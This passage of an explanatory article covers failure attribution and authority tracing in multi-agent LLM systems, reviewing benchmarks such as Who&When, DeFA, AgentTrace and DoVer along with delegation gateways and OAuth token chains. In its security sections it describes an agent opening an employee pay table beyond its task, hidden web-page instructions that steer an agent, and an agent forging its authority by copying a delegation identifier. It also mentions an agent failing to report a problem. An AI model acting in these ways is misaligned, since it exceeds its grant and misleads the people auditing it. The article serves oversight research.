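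The run then has to wait for an answer, and the user may be looking at something else when the question arrives. Codex and Claude Code both show which subagent is asking, and Codex lets the user open its conversation before deciding. If there are many questions, people may start approving them without reading. In Claude Code, a user can also grant permission for the rest of the session, and this applies to the whole session, not just to the subagent that asked. If a user hurriedly gives the Reviewer this kind of permission to publish, other agents could then publish without asking.

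## Does the recorded tree reveal which agent caused a failure?

The recorded tree usually doesn't reveal which agent caused a failure, because errors spread with information, which often travels outside the invocation path. In the sales example, the Writer's old figure came from Search-2, which is not on the Writer's invocation path.

### Adding the flow of information

If agents shared information only through task messages and returned results, all of it would move along the tree's lines, down with a task or up with a result, as the old figure did. The tree and timestamps would then show which agents could have supplied the figure. In this run, they rule out only the Reviewer, which started after the Writer had finished the draft.

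To narrow the search further, software has to record the information itself, and some of the routes don't follow the tree at all:

| Route | What the software has to record |
| :-- | :-- |
| Task message | the text, and which agent received it |
| Returned result | the text, and which later model calls had it in their input |
| Shared file | every write and read, with the version of the file |
| Memory kept between runs | an identifier for each note, and the agent and run that wrote it |

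When agents share memory across runs, the agent that caused a failure may not appear in the trace of the run that failed. If a search agent had saved the wrong figure in a memory store last week and the Writer had read it today, today's tree would not include that search agent.

Even a complete record of these routes shows only what an agent received, not what it used, so a person or a model still has to read the text.

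### When is a step responsible?

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that many later studies have adopted. Under this definition, a mistaken step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to adjust.

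In their notation, Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest *t* counts as the cause.

Several steps in the sales example meet this criterion, because the report would have been right if Search-2 had noticed the page's date, if the Researcher or the Writer had checked the figure, or if the Reviewer had sent the draft back. Choosing the earliest step makes Search-2 responsible. This rule gives every run a single answer, which is convenient for a test, but the later agents still missed the error. A developer may also find it easier to improve one Reviewer than every search agent.

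In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, they hold that agent responsible. Under this rule, the blame moves from Search-2 to the Reviewer if checking figures was the Reviewer's job.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the run never recovers. They describe a run from Zhang and colleagues' data in which the orchestrator switched from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent and so recovered from the mistake labelled as decisive. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. Scores from tests that define the decisive failure differently therefore don't measure quite the same skill.

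### Asking a model to find the fault

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, creating a new team for each question. The other system, Magentic-One, was built by hand and has an orchestrator that directs agents to browse the web, read files and write code. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for the failure in each run.

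They then asked GPT-4o to find the fault in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table shows averages over both types of system, with and without the correct answer to the question available to the model.

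| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When GPT-4o read the whole log, it was better at identifying the responsible agent but located the decisive step less accurately than chance. On the longest logs, of about 100 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. They did better at summarising many runs, where each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

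Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs and considered the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' rules also raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24% when it had the correct answer to the task.

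### The best results of 2026

The highest scores on Who&When come from methods that first work out how the steps depend on one another. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, do this in four stages:

1. A model writes rules for matching instructions with their execution, and tool requests with their results. An ordinary program applies the rules to the log.
2. A model adds an edge wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one.
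3. A model marks suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected.
4. A model compares the candidates and chooses the decisive step.

In one run, the web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The edges connect the three steps, and the text shows that the table was correct and the comparison was wrong. DeFA identified step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the annotators had.

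Using GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the decisive step in 52.7%. The all-at-once prompt with the same model found the decisive step in only 17.9%, so most of the gain came from the method. But in runs of 33 to 130 steps, which are the most tedious to read by hand, DeFA found just 17.2% of the decisive steps.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces errors along the flow of information, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Using GPT-4o, without being given the correct answers, the method found 32.8% of the decisive steps in the Magentic-One runs and 50% in the algorithm-generated ones, or about 45% overall.

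*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) gives each step an error score based on its content and its place in the sequence, without generating text. It takes 79% less time than the fastest method that prompts a language model, and Zhu reports that it identifies the faulty step more accurately than the language-model methods in the comparison.

Chen and colleagues instead made the record more complete. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the full input each one received, which a reader needs to tell whether an agent made an error or was given one. They estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the record. Their test, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs, the agents' configuration, and software for running the systems again. A model that could browse these records found the right step in 30% of cases. This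 fell to 19% without the inputs and 17% without both the inputs and the configuration.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### AgentTrace, or walking back from the error

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent records, separate methods that organise a record from methods that draw conclusions from it. They put AgentRx in the first group because it converts logs to a common format, along with a program called AgentTrace that builds a graph of causes. Who&When and DoVer belong to the second group. (AgentRx and AgentTrace also draw conclusions, but the survey gives each study only one place.)

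Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, finds suspects without calling a language model:

1. Each action in the log becomes a point in a graph.
2. The program draws an edge between consecutive actions by the same agent, between sending a message and receiving it, and between producing some data and using it.
3. Starting where the error became visible, the program collects the actions with an edge leading there, then the actions that lead to those, up to a set depth.
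4. It gives every action it has collected a score and lists the highest first.

The score is a weighted sum of five groups of features:

```
score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content
        + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence
```

Position covers where the action is in the run and how far it is from the error. Structure measures how many other actions it connects to. Content includes a search for words such as "error" and "maybe". Flow includes whether the agent changes, and confidence covers how sure the agent said it was.

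In the sales example, the walk would start at the Reviewer's call to publish and go back through the draft, the Coordinator's request and the Researcher's summary until it reached both searches, including Search-2, which the invocation path misses. But the two searches have almost the same position and connections, and Search-2 stated the old figure confidently, so the score does little to distinguish them.

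Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 artificial failures in ten fields, including software, customer service and finance. Each run had 8 to 15 actions and one inserted error.

| Method | Right action ranked first | Right action in the top three |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| AgentTrace | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4, reading the whole run | 68.5% | 81.4% |
| The action just before the error | 12.7% | 38.2% |
| Random choice | 9.1% | 27.3% |
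| The first action | 3.6% | 10.9% |

AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run on average, and GPT-4 took 8.3 seconds.

Most of this accuracy comes from the position features, which alone put the right action first in 87.3% of cases, compared with 34.5% for the structure features alone. Wang inserted 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3, so a program that always chose the more common of these two steps would be right at least 30% of the time, far more often than any of the three simple rules in the table. AgentTrace can't be relying entirely on this pattern, because it also correctly ranked 92.7% of the errors at step 7 or later.

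The printed formula makes the result harder to interpret. Two of its four position features are the action's place counted from the start and from the end. After scaling, these always add up to one, so their sum can't rank one action above another. In a run where each action follows the last, the other two features (distance to the error and depth in the graph) would also have a constant sum, if depth means distance from the start. The program may calculate position differently from the formula.

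Wang argues that early errors also dominate in real systems because early plans shape everything that follows. Chen and colleagues' data partly support this. The decisive steps were mostly early in Magentic-One and in a programming agent, but were spread over the whole run in the teams that an algorithm had assembled. A program tuned to early errors could therefore do well with one company's agents and badly with another's.

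### Are inserted errors easier to find?

AgentTrace and other methods score much higher on artificial failures. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's makers inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Because the makers know which change caused each failure, their labels are more reliable than an expert's judgement.

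Deng and colleagues tested 300 of its text-only runs. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of them. With the same model, the simple all-at-once prompt found the right step in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on Who&When.

Possible reasons for this large difference are that many of the runs in Who&When Pro are shorter, their labels are cleaner, and an inserted error may stand out from the text around it, but the data don't show how much each contributes. Inserted errors can also leave clues that no real failure would have. *BLADE* (2026) reports an evaluation in which the researchers first removed benchmark data that revealed where the errors had been inserted. A score on artificial failures is good evidence that a method can follow a known error through a run, but weaker evidence that it can find the cause of a real one.

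### Recording messages and injecting faults

Researchers can also insert faults while the agents are running and look at the effects in the trace. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool for this on top of OpenTelemetry. In their small demonstration, a Planner writes a plan and sends it to a Coder. The trace looks roughly like this:

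```
session
├── segment: planning
│   └── agent_step: Planner
│       ├── llm_call
│       └── a2a_send       (to the Coder)
└── segment: coding
    └── agent_step: Coder
        ├── a2a_receive    (from the Planner)
        └── llm_call
```

This tree groups the agents' work by phase. The Coder's step is below the coding phase, not below the Planner, so the levels of the tree don't show who invoked whom. Message spans link the agents instead, and each one records the sender, the receiver, a message identifier, a preview of the text and a hash (a short code calculated from the text). The tool can also send the trace context with the message.

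Software can use the hash to recognise the same message in two places, but only if the text is identical. Once the Researcher has written Search-2's result into a summary, the summary has a different hash, and only the preview or the stored text can show that the old figure is still there.

The fault-injection tool can delay, drop or shorten messages, make a tool appear to be missing, and return garbled output from tools and models. A faulty span stays in its normal place in the trace, with a note of the injected fault, so developers can compare it with the span from a normal run.

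In their first tests, Seyedghorban and colleagues used only one-second delays, either in the Planner's first model call or in the message to the next agent. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition and divided the extra running time by the length of the delay.

| System | Delayed model call | Delayed message |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Planner and Coder | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| ChatDev, a larger team of programming agents | 48.1 | 59.2 |

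The figures are averages. In ChatDev, one second of delay seems to have added almost a minute, which the researchers interpret as a small disturbance cascading through many later steps. But the medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. ChatDev's running time could also vary without any fault, so attributing the extra time to the delay would require knowing how much normal runs differ.

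The traces made these slowdowns measurable. The researchers never inserted a wrong fact, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could find one. The tool could shorten a message so that it loses a price limit or a date, which would be a more relevant test of failure attribution.

### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, a program by Barke and colleagues, adds evidence that a person can check. It converts the log to a common format, then creates rules from the tool descriptions, any company policy, the task and the run so far. It checks the rules at every step and lists each violation with the text that proves it. A language model uses this list and the run to choose the first violation that is enough to explain the failure. The model can disregard a violation if the context shows that the step was fine.

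In one example, a shop's assistant reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx created a rule that this number must match the shop's data, counted the options in the tool's response, and found a different number. A developer can repeat this count without trusting the model's overall verdict.

For the sales report, a rule might require every figure to come from a page published this year. AgentRx could then flag Search-2 directly, if it generated that rule and the log included the page's date. This check wouldn't require knowing how the figure reached the Writer, unlike a walk back through the graph.

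Barke and colleagues built their own test of 170 failed runs. They counted as a failure any point where an agent made no progress towards a correct result, and 68% of the 44 runs from Magentic-One contained at least two. A list of violations will therefore often be long, and the model still has to identify which one mattered. In Deng and colleagues' comparison on Who&When with GLM-5.2, AgentRx found the right step in 38.6% of runs, about twice as often as the all-at-once prompt but less often than DeFA.

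### Changing a step and running the agents again

All the methods so far infer from a finished log that a correction would have helped. DoVer makes the correction and checks the result. Wang and colleagues consider this a different kind of evidence. A statistical pattern or a resemblance to earlier failures makes it plausible that a particular step caused the failure, while a controlled rerun shows what changes when that step is altered.

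DoVer builds on AGDebugger, the interactive tool that lets a person edit a message and resume the run from there, but leaves the work to a model:

1. The model splits the log into trials, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each trial, it names a suspected step and agent and gives a reason.
3. It turns the suspicion into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction for another agent.
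4. The software restores the agents to the point before the edit and continues from there. It repeats this three times to reduce the effect of luck.

Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but the runs still failed and got little or no closer to the answer. If the agents didn't carry out the edit, the result is usually inconclusive. The table gives the results for Magentic-One.

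| Source of the tasks | Edited trials | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| AssistantBench tasks in Who&When | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

One suspicion was refuted on a question about a train timetable. The model had attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file, so the edit instructed the agent to open it. The agent had already opened the file, and the runs failed again. A developer reading only the log might have accepted the model's explanation.

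Many trials were inconclusive because an agent could not follow the new instruction. In one, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues then gave it a tool for scrolling to the end and improved its handling of PDF files, and DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases. A failed intervention can therefore reveal a missing tool that nobody would have found by asking which agent made a mistake.

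A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited step was the original cause. Suppose DoVer identified the Writer as the possible cause and changed its instructions to "check the date of every figure". The report might come out right, and DoVer would confirm the Writer as the cause, even though Search-2 had introduced the error. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could repair the same run, so they measure repairs instead of agreement with a label. A failed edit doesn't rule out a step either, since another correction at the same point might have worked.

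Reruns also improve attribution slightly. Chen and colleagues let a model check its attributions by rerunning the system from the suspected step. Its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, while its accuracy in identifying the agent barely changed.

### The same log with and without parent links

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of the tree. To do that, researchers would give the same model the same log with and without the parent identifiers, and leave everything else unchanged.

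Deng and colleagues come closest to answering this question. In one version of DeFA, they kept the same candidate steps and their text but removed the edges that show how an error spread, along with the explanations attached to those edges. Step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, and agent accuracy from 72.3% to 57.1%. This is good evidence that relations between steps help a model find the cause. However, a model had selected or inferred these edges by reading the log, and they mostly describe the flow of information. Removing the explanations also removed some of the model's earlier reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show what recorded parent identifiers would add.

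The other comparisons change even more things at once. Chen and colleagues removed whole inputs and descriptions of the system, which contain far more than the invoker's name. When Liao and colleagues switched off the part of their method that follows errors through the run, step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs dropped from 32.8% to 1.7%, but the method could then choose only from repeated loops. AgentTrace's structure features count three kinds of edges, none of which is simply an invocation.

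Who&When would also be poorly suited to the missing experiment. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so there are no parallel searches to confuse with one another. In Magentic-One, one orchestrator directs a fixed set of agents, and a reader who knows this can work out every agent's parent without a recorded tree. Parent identifiers should matter more in runs with several levels of agents, where many copies of an agent work at the same time.

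A useful test would therefore need failed runs of that sort and separate results for each type of failure. Parent links would probably help most with bad instructions and least with a case like the old sales figure. Researchers could also include a version with deliberately wrong parent identifiers, and if the model's answers stayed the same, that would show it was not using the tree.

Wang and colleagues raise a further problem that better links would not solve. Some failures arise between agents, in an exchange or a dependency, but the test requires naming one agent or step. In one run that Ma and colleagues describe, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. The record can show both actions and who invoked whom, but not which agent is to blame.

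## Can a trace show on whose authority an agent acted?

An ordinary trace can't show on whose authority an agent acted, because its parent fields record only which operation started which. The trace of the sales example looks the same whether the Reviewer's permission to publish came from the user or from the company.

### One grant, several traces

A delegation (a grant of authority to an agent) often lasts longer than a run. Suppose the user lets the Coordinator read the company's sales records for the rest of the year and asks for a new report every Monday. Each Monday's run has its own trace, and no parent field connects the traces, but all the runs depend on the same delegation.

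One trace can also contain actions taken under several grants. Suppose the Reviewer publishes under a standing permission from the company's press office. Each Monday's trace then contains reading that the user authorised and a publication that the press office authorised. If the user withdrew their grant, the Reviewer would still have permission to publish.

To find everything that agents did under the user's grant, an investigator therefore needs part of every Monday's trace. An investigator who assumed that one trace contains exactly what was done under one grant would wrongly attribute the publication to the user's grant and miss what agents did under it on all the other Mondays.

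### Two graphs and a missing relation

Mishra and Sharad use these symbols for their execution graph, their authority graph and the relation that connects them:

| Symbol | Meaning | In a standard record? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| E | the events, such as tool calls | yes |
| R_causal | which event led to which | yes, where tracing works |
| G_exec = (E, R_causal) | the execution graph | yes, where tracing works |
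| D | the delegations | no |
| R_lineage | which delegation an agent or user derived from which | no |
| G_auth = (D, R_lineage) | the authority graph | no |
| R_auth | which event took place under which delegation | no |

The authority graph has no loops, so software can start at any delegation and collect everything derived from it. An investigator needs R_auth to trace an action to a permission.

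Mishra and Sharad give an example with six events to show that a trace doesn't determine R_auth. In it, one agent holds two delegations, d1 and d2, for overlapping periods, and uses a file store (Drive), a messaging service (Slack) and a document site (Confluence).

```
e1   Drive        read    trace A
e2   Slack        read    trace B
e3   Drive        read    trace A
e4   Confluence   read    trace B
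e5   Slack        post    trace B
e6   Drive        write   trace A
```

The paper proposes two rules for assigning events to d1 and d2, but both give the same assignment in its printed example. The first rule assigns events in trace A to d1 and events in trace B to d2. The second assigns Drive events to d1 and the rest to d2. The Drive events are exactly the events in trace A, so both rules assign e1, e3 and e6 to d1.

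The example can easily be repaired by making d1 a grant to read and d2 a grant to write. Then e1 to e4 belong to d1, and e5 and e6 belong to d2. This division differs from the division by trace, but the record's six lines fit both equally well.

The general proof doesn't depend on the faulty example:

1. Take any record with at least two events, and two delegations, d1 and d2.
2. Choose two different sets of events, S and S′, each containing some of the events but not all of them.
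3. In one assignment, the events in S belong to d1 and the others to d2. In the other assignment, the events in S′ belong to d1 and the others to d2.
4. The record contains the events, the links between them and the details of each event (attr). None of these depends on the assignment, so the record is identical in both cases.

Mishra and Sharad write the act of recording as a function F that takes the full facts and returns what the record keeps:

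```
F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)
```

Because F returns the same result for both assignments, nobody can tell from the record which one is right. The paper therefore calls R_auth "non-identifiable". With six events and two delegations, 62 assignments give each delegation at least one event, and the record fits them all.

### What the proof assumes

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that no recorded field encodes the delegation. F leaves out R_auth by definition, so its output can't distinguish one R_auth from another. The proof is still a useful warning against expecting a cleverer analysis of the same logs to show on whose authority an agent acted. It doesn't show that a particular company's logs lack this information, or how often a sensible guess would be wrong.

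Real records often contain clues. If d1 and d2 came from different users and every event included the user's name, the assignment would be simple. An identifier for the access token used in each call could also settle it. The grants can help too, because a read-only grant can't cover e5 or e6. The proof allows any division of the events, even ones the permissions would rule out.

These clues are not enough when one user gives the same agent several overlapping tasks with similar permissions. Mishra and Sharad describe a case in which one agent, working for one user, reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, all in a short period. Each of these five events has its own trace. Grouping them by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. All three groupings are plausible. This example does work as printed.

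### Recording the grant at a gateway

Mishra and Sharad's solution is to record the delegation at the moment of the action. They place a gateway, a program that handles every tool call, between the agents and their tools. For each call, the gateway does the following:

1. It identifies the user or service that the agent is acting for, over an authenticated connection.
2. It attaches a delegation identifier that it has created or checked itself.
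3. If the delegation derives from another, it adds the identifier of the parent delegation.
4. It translates the tool's own name for the operation into a common verb, such as read, write, share or invoke.
5. It writes the event to the record. If it can't find a delegation, it marks the event as unbound.

The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or documents. With D1 as the user's grant to the Coordinator and D7 as the press office's grant to the Reviewer, part of its record for two Mondays might look like this:

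| Trace | Agent | Action | Delegation | Parent delegation |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| first Monday | Researcher | read sales records | D2 | D1 |
| first Monday | Reviewer | share report | D7 | none |
| second Monday | Researcher | read sales records | D3 | D1 |
| second Monday | Reviewer | share report | D7 | none |

The Coordinator derived D2 and D3, which are narrower grants, from D1 for each run. To find everything agents did under the user's grant, software selects D1 and every delegation below it. The result contains both of the Researcher's actions and neither of the Reviewer's, although each trace contains one action by each of these agents.

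The parent delegation has the same role in the authority graph as the parent span in a trace, but the two can point to different agents. For example, the Reviewer's span is below the Writer's, but D7 has no parent.

The same record can show that an agent has begun to do more than its task suggests. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks an agent to summarise a quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read channel. In separate logs, these would look like four unrelated actions. With a shared delegation identifier, software can put them in order and flag the first use of a new kind of data if nobody had approved wider access.

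However, the gateway's record doesn't show whether the user wanted the agent to take these actions. If hidden instructions in a web page led the agent to open the pay table, the gateway would still record the action under the user's delegation. That record would be correct, because the agent did use the user's authority, but it wouldn't be evidence that the user asked for the table. The record also leaves out any action that bypasses the gateway.

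### Why a label alone is not enough

OpenTelemetry can already carry extra values along with the trace context, so a developer could simply add a field called delegation_id. Mishra and Sharad accept this as a way to move the identifier between programs, but give four reasons why it isn't enough:

- The field doesn't connect a delegation to the ones derived from it, so a search for D1 would miss D2 and D3.
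- There is no rule about who may create an identifier or how it relates to an authenticated user.
- Tools describe their operations differently, so events with the same identifier are still hard to compare.
- If the field is empty, the reader can't tell whether the agent acted without a delegation or the software lost the identifier.

These objections apply to a field without rules. A company could add the rules to its OpenTelemetry traces and get much the same benefits, and Mishra and Sharad intend their model to work with OpenTelemetry. The most serious problem is probably the lack of control over who creates identifiers. An agent that can fill in its own delegation identifier can copy one from a harmless task, and the record will then show the wrong authority instead of none. A gateway that creates the identifiers can reject the copy, and can also raise an alarm if one identifier appears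 with two different users.

Mishra and Sharad also reject the simpler idea of using a session or task identifier. Agents on different systems may each open a separate session, and a retry may open another, so one delegation can have many session identifiers and no record of how they relate.

### Testing the gateway against ordinary logs

Mishra and Sharad compared the gateway with three ways of grouping events from ordinary records. The first groups events by trace identifier, or by session or task identifier if there is no trace identifier. The second groups events that are close in time, using the best of three windows (5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes). The third is a hybrid that merges the trace and session groups by time, user, agent and tool, roughly as security teams do now.

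They tested these methods on three kinds of artificial workflow, with 3,000 runs of each. In one, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results. In another, agents start further agents and pass authority to them. In the last, an agent retries and backtracks. The simulated company had 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and only 60 to 80% of events had trace identifiers.

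Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method correctly groups together. The table gives recall for the median delegation and for one at the 5th percentile, which is among the worst. Ambiguity is meant to be the number of groupings that fit the record, so lower is better.

| Workflow | Method | Median recall | Recall at 5th percentile | Median ambiguity |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: | --: |
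| Parallel reads | trace | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 |
| | time window | 1 | 0.79 | 169 |
| | hybrid | 1 | 1 | 1,543 |
| Several agents | trace | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| | time window | 1 | 1 | 10,856 |
| | hybrid | 1 | 1 | 107,718 |
| Retries | trace | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |
| | time window | 1 | 0.68 | 130 |
| | hybrid | 1 | 1 | 1,107 |

The gateway scores 1 on both measures for every event that passes through it because the experiment uses the gateway's own delegation records as the correct answers. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this and present the experiment as a measurement of how badly the other methods do.

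The results show that grouping by trace can fail badly. The median delegation covered 35 unconnected pieces of the execution graph in the workflow with parallel reads and 55 in the workflow with retries, so a method that returns one piece at a time will miss nearly all of a typical delegation. But Mishra and Sharad chose the simulation's settings to provoke such failures, so the results don't show how often they happen in real companies.

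The hybrid method is harder to judge because the main results don't include precision, the share of events in a group that belong there. It found all the events of nearly every delegation, but a method that put every event in the company into one group would also have a recall of 1. Mishra and Sharad write that the ordinary methods mix events from overlapping delegations, which is likely, but without precision the reader can't tell how much better the gateway is.

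The paper's text makes the hybrid method look worse than its table does. The text attributes the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid method and the ambiguity of 10,856 to grouping by trace, but the table gives both figures for the time window. If the table is right, the best alternative to the gateway had no weak cases on recall.

The ambiguity score doesn't fill the gap either. Mishra and Sharad prove that a record with dozens of events fits an enormous number of groupings, yet grouping by trace has a median score of 1, so the experiment must have counted something narrower than the definition suggests. A low score also doesn't mean a grouping is right, since grouping by trace scored 1 on parallel reads while missing 94% of the median delegation's events.

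The workflow with several agents matters most for agent trees, and it was the easiest. Each delegation produced a single connected trace, so grouping by trace found all the events of the median delegation. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the setup. The experiment therefore didn't test the case in which a subagent on another system starts a new trace and only the parent delegation connects it to the rest.

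They measured the overhead in a small deployment with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. The average event grew by 247 bytes (72%), from 341 to 588. The median added delay at the gateway was 0.01 milliseconds, and 95% of calls took at most 0.29 milliseconds longer, which is negligible beside the time a model call takes. Storage could matter more, because the simulated company produces between 4 million and 1 billion events a day, so the extra fields would add between about 1 and 247 gigabytes a day before compression.

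Searches with the new fields took about as long as searches without them but were simpler to write. Mishra and Sharad counted the steps in their own queries and found that a typical question about a delegation takes 1 to 3 steps with the fields, compared with 6 to 14 without them. They did not time any analysts.

### Tokens that list the agents

A gateway's record is useful to the company that runs the gateway, but another company's publishing service has no access to it, so that service needs proof of authority with each request. On the web, that proof is usually a token issued under OAuth, an open standard that lets a program use someone's account on another service without their password. The user approves the access, an authorization server issues a token, and the program sends the token with each request.

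*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) defines how a program can exchange a token it has received for a new one that suits the next service. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. With delegation, the token also names the agent acting for the user, in a field called `act` (for "actor").

Suppose that the user, not the press office, gave permission to publish, and that the permission passed from the Coordinator to the Writer and then to the Reviewer:

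1. The Coordinator has a token with the user as its subject and the Coordinator as its actor.
2. The Coordinator's program sends this token to the Writer along with the task. The Writer's program presents it to the authorization server, together with a token that identifies the Writer. The server issues a new token with the Writer as the actor and the Coordinator nested inside as the previous actor.
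3. The Reviewer's program does the same with the Writer's token.

The main fields of the final token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "aud": "https://publish.example.com",
  "scope": "publish",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reviewer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "writer",
      "act": {
        "sub": "coordinator"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the user, and the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token. The outermost actor, the Reviewer, is making the request, and the most deeply nested actor, the Coordinator, acted first. If the server signs the token, the publishing service can check that nobody has changed it.

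Here the chain of actors matches the invocation path. If the Reviewer used the press office's permission instead, the token would have the press office as its subject and the Reviewer as its only actor, but the trace would be the same. Search-2 appears in neither token because it supplied a figure, not a permission.

Under RFC 8693, a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier, nested actors as "informational only". The publishing service could therefore refuse a request because it came from the Reviewer, but not because the Coordinator had taken part. The chain of actors serves as a record for people who investigate later.

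That history can also have gaps. The authorization server may omit the actor. If the Writer handed its own token to the Reviewer without an exchange, the publishing service might accept it and record the Writer as the actor. RFC 8693 doesn't specify how to record the Writer if the Reviewer returns the draft and the Writer exchanges a token again, so one server might list the Writer twice and another only once.

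Cancelling a permission is also difficult, because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the user revokes the Coordinator's token, the Reviewer's token may continue to work until it expires. Jones suggests giving tokens short lifetimes and narrow scopes to limit the damage.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that OAuth has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking a chain of actors over several token exchanges. They propose six sets of rules that developers could choose from. Some disclose the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across different types of token. Both documents are drafts.

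Under a rule called *attenuation*, an agent that passes on its permissions can narrow them but never widen them, and cryptography can enforce this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also describes VERA, a system for withdrawing permissions when several users share an agent. If two users had each authorised the same search agent and one withdrew that authorisation, VERA would let the agent keep its access as long as the other user's grant was still valid. An agent tree would represent this poorly because it gives each agent a single parent.

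None of this puts the authority into the trace automatically. The program that calls the publishing tool can copy the subject, the actors and an identifier for the grant into the tool call's span, which would supply the missing entry in R_auth. It shouldn't copy the token itself, because many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and an intruder who read the trace could use any that were still valid.

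### A grant signed by the user

In token exchange, the authorization server vouches for the grant. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user should sign it as well. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for signing in, and has three tokens:

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
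| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| User's ID token | the sign-in provider | who the user is, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | the agent's registration as an OAuth client | an identifier for the agent, and possibly its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | the user, with a digital signature | references to the other two tokens, the scope of the permission, and when it expires or how to revoke it |

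The user signs in, registers the agent with the provider and then issues the delegation token. Before granting access, a service checks that the token refers to a valid user and a properly registered agent. The token can also contain an address for audit records, which would help connect the service's log to the user's own.

A signature is better evidence than a name in a log, because the user can't easily claim that the agent invented the permission, but it doesn't prove that the user understood what they were granting. People prefer to give permission in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too vague for software to enforce alone. They suggest that a model translate the user's words into exact rules about files and services, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. If the model translated "publish the sales report" as access to every report, and the user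 approved it in a hurry, the delegation token would be valid and the record would show an authorised action.

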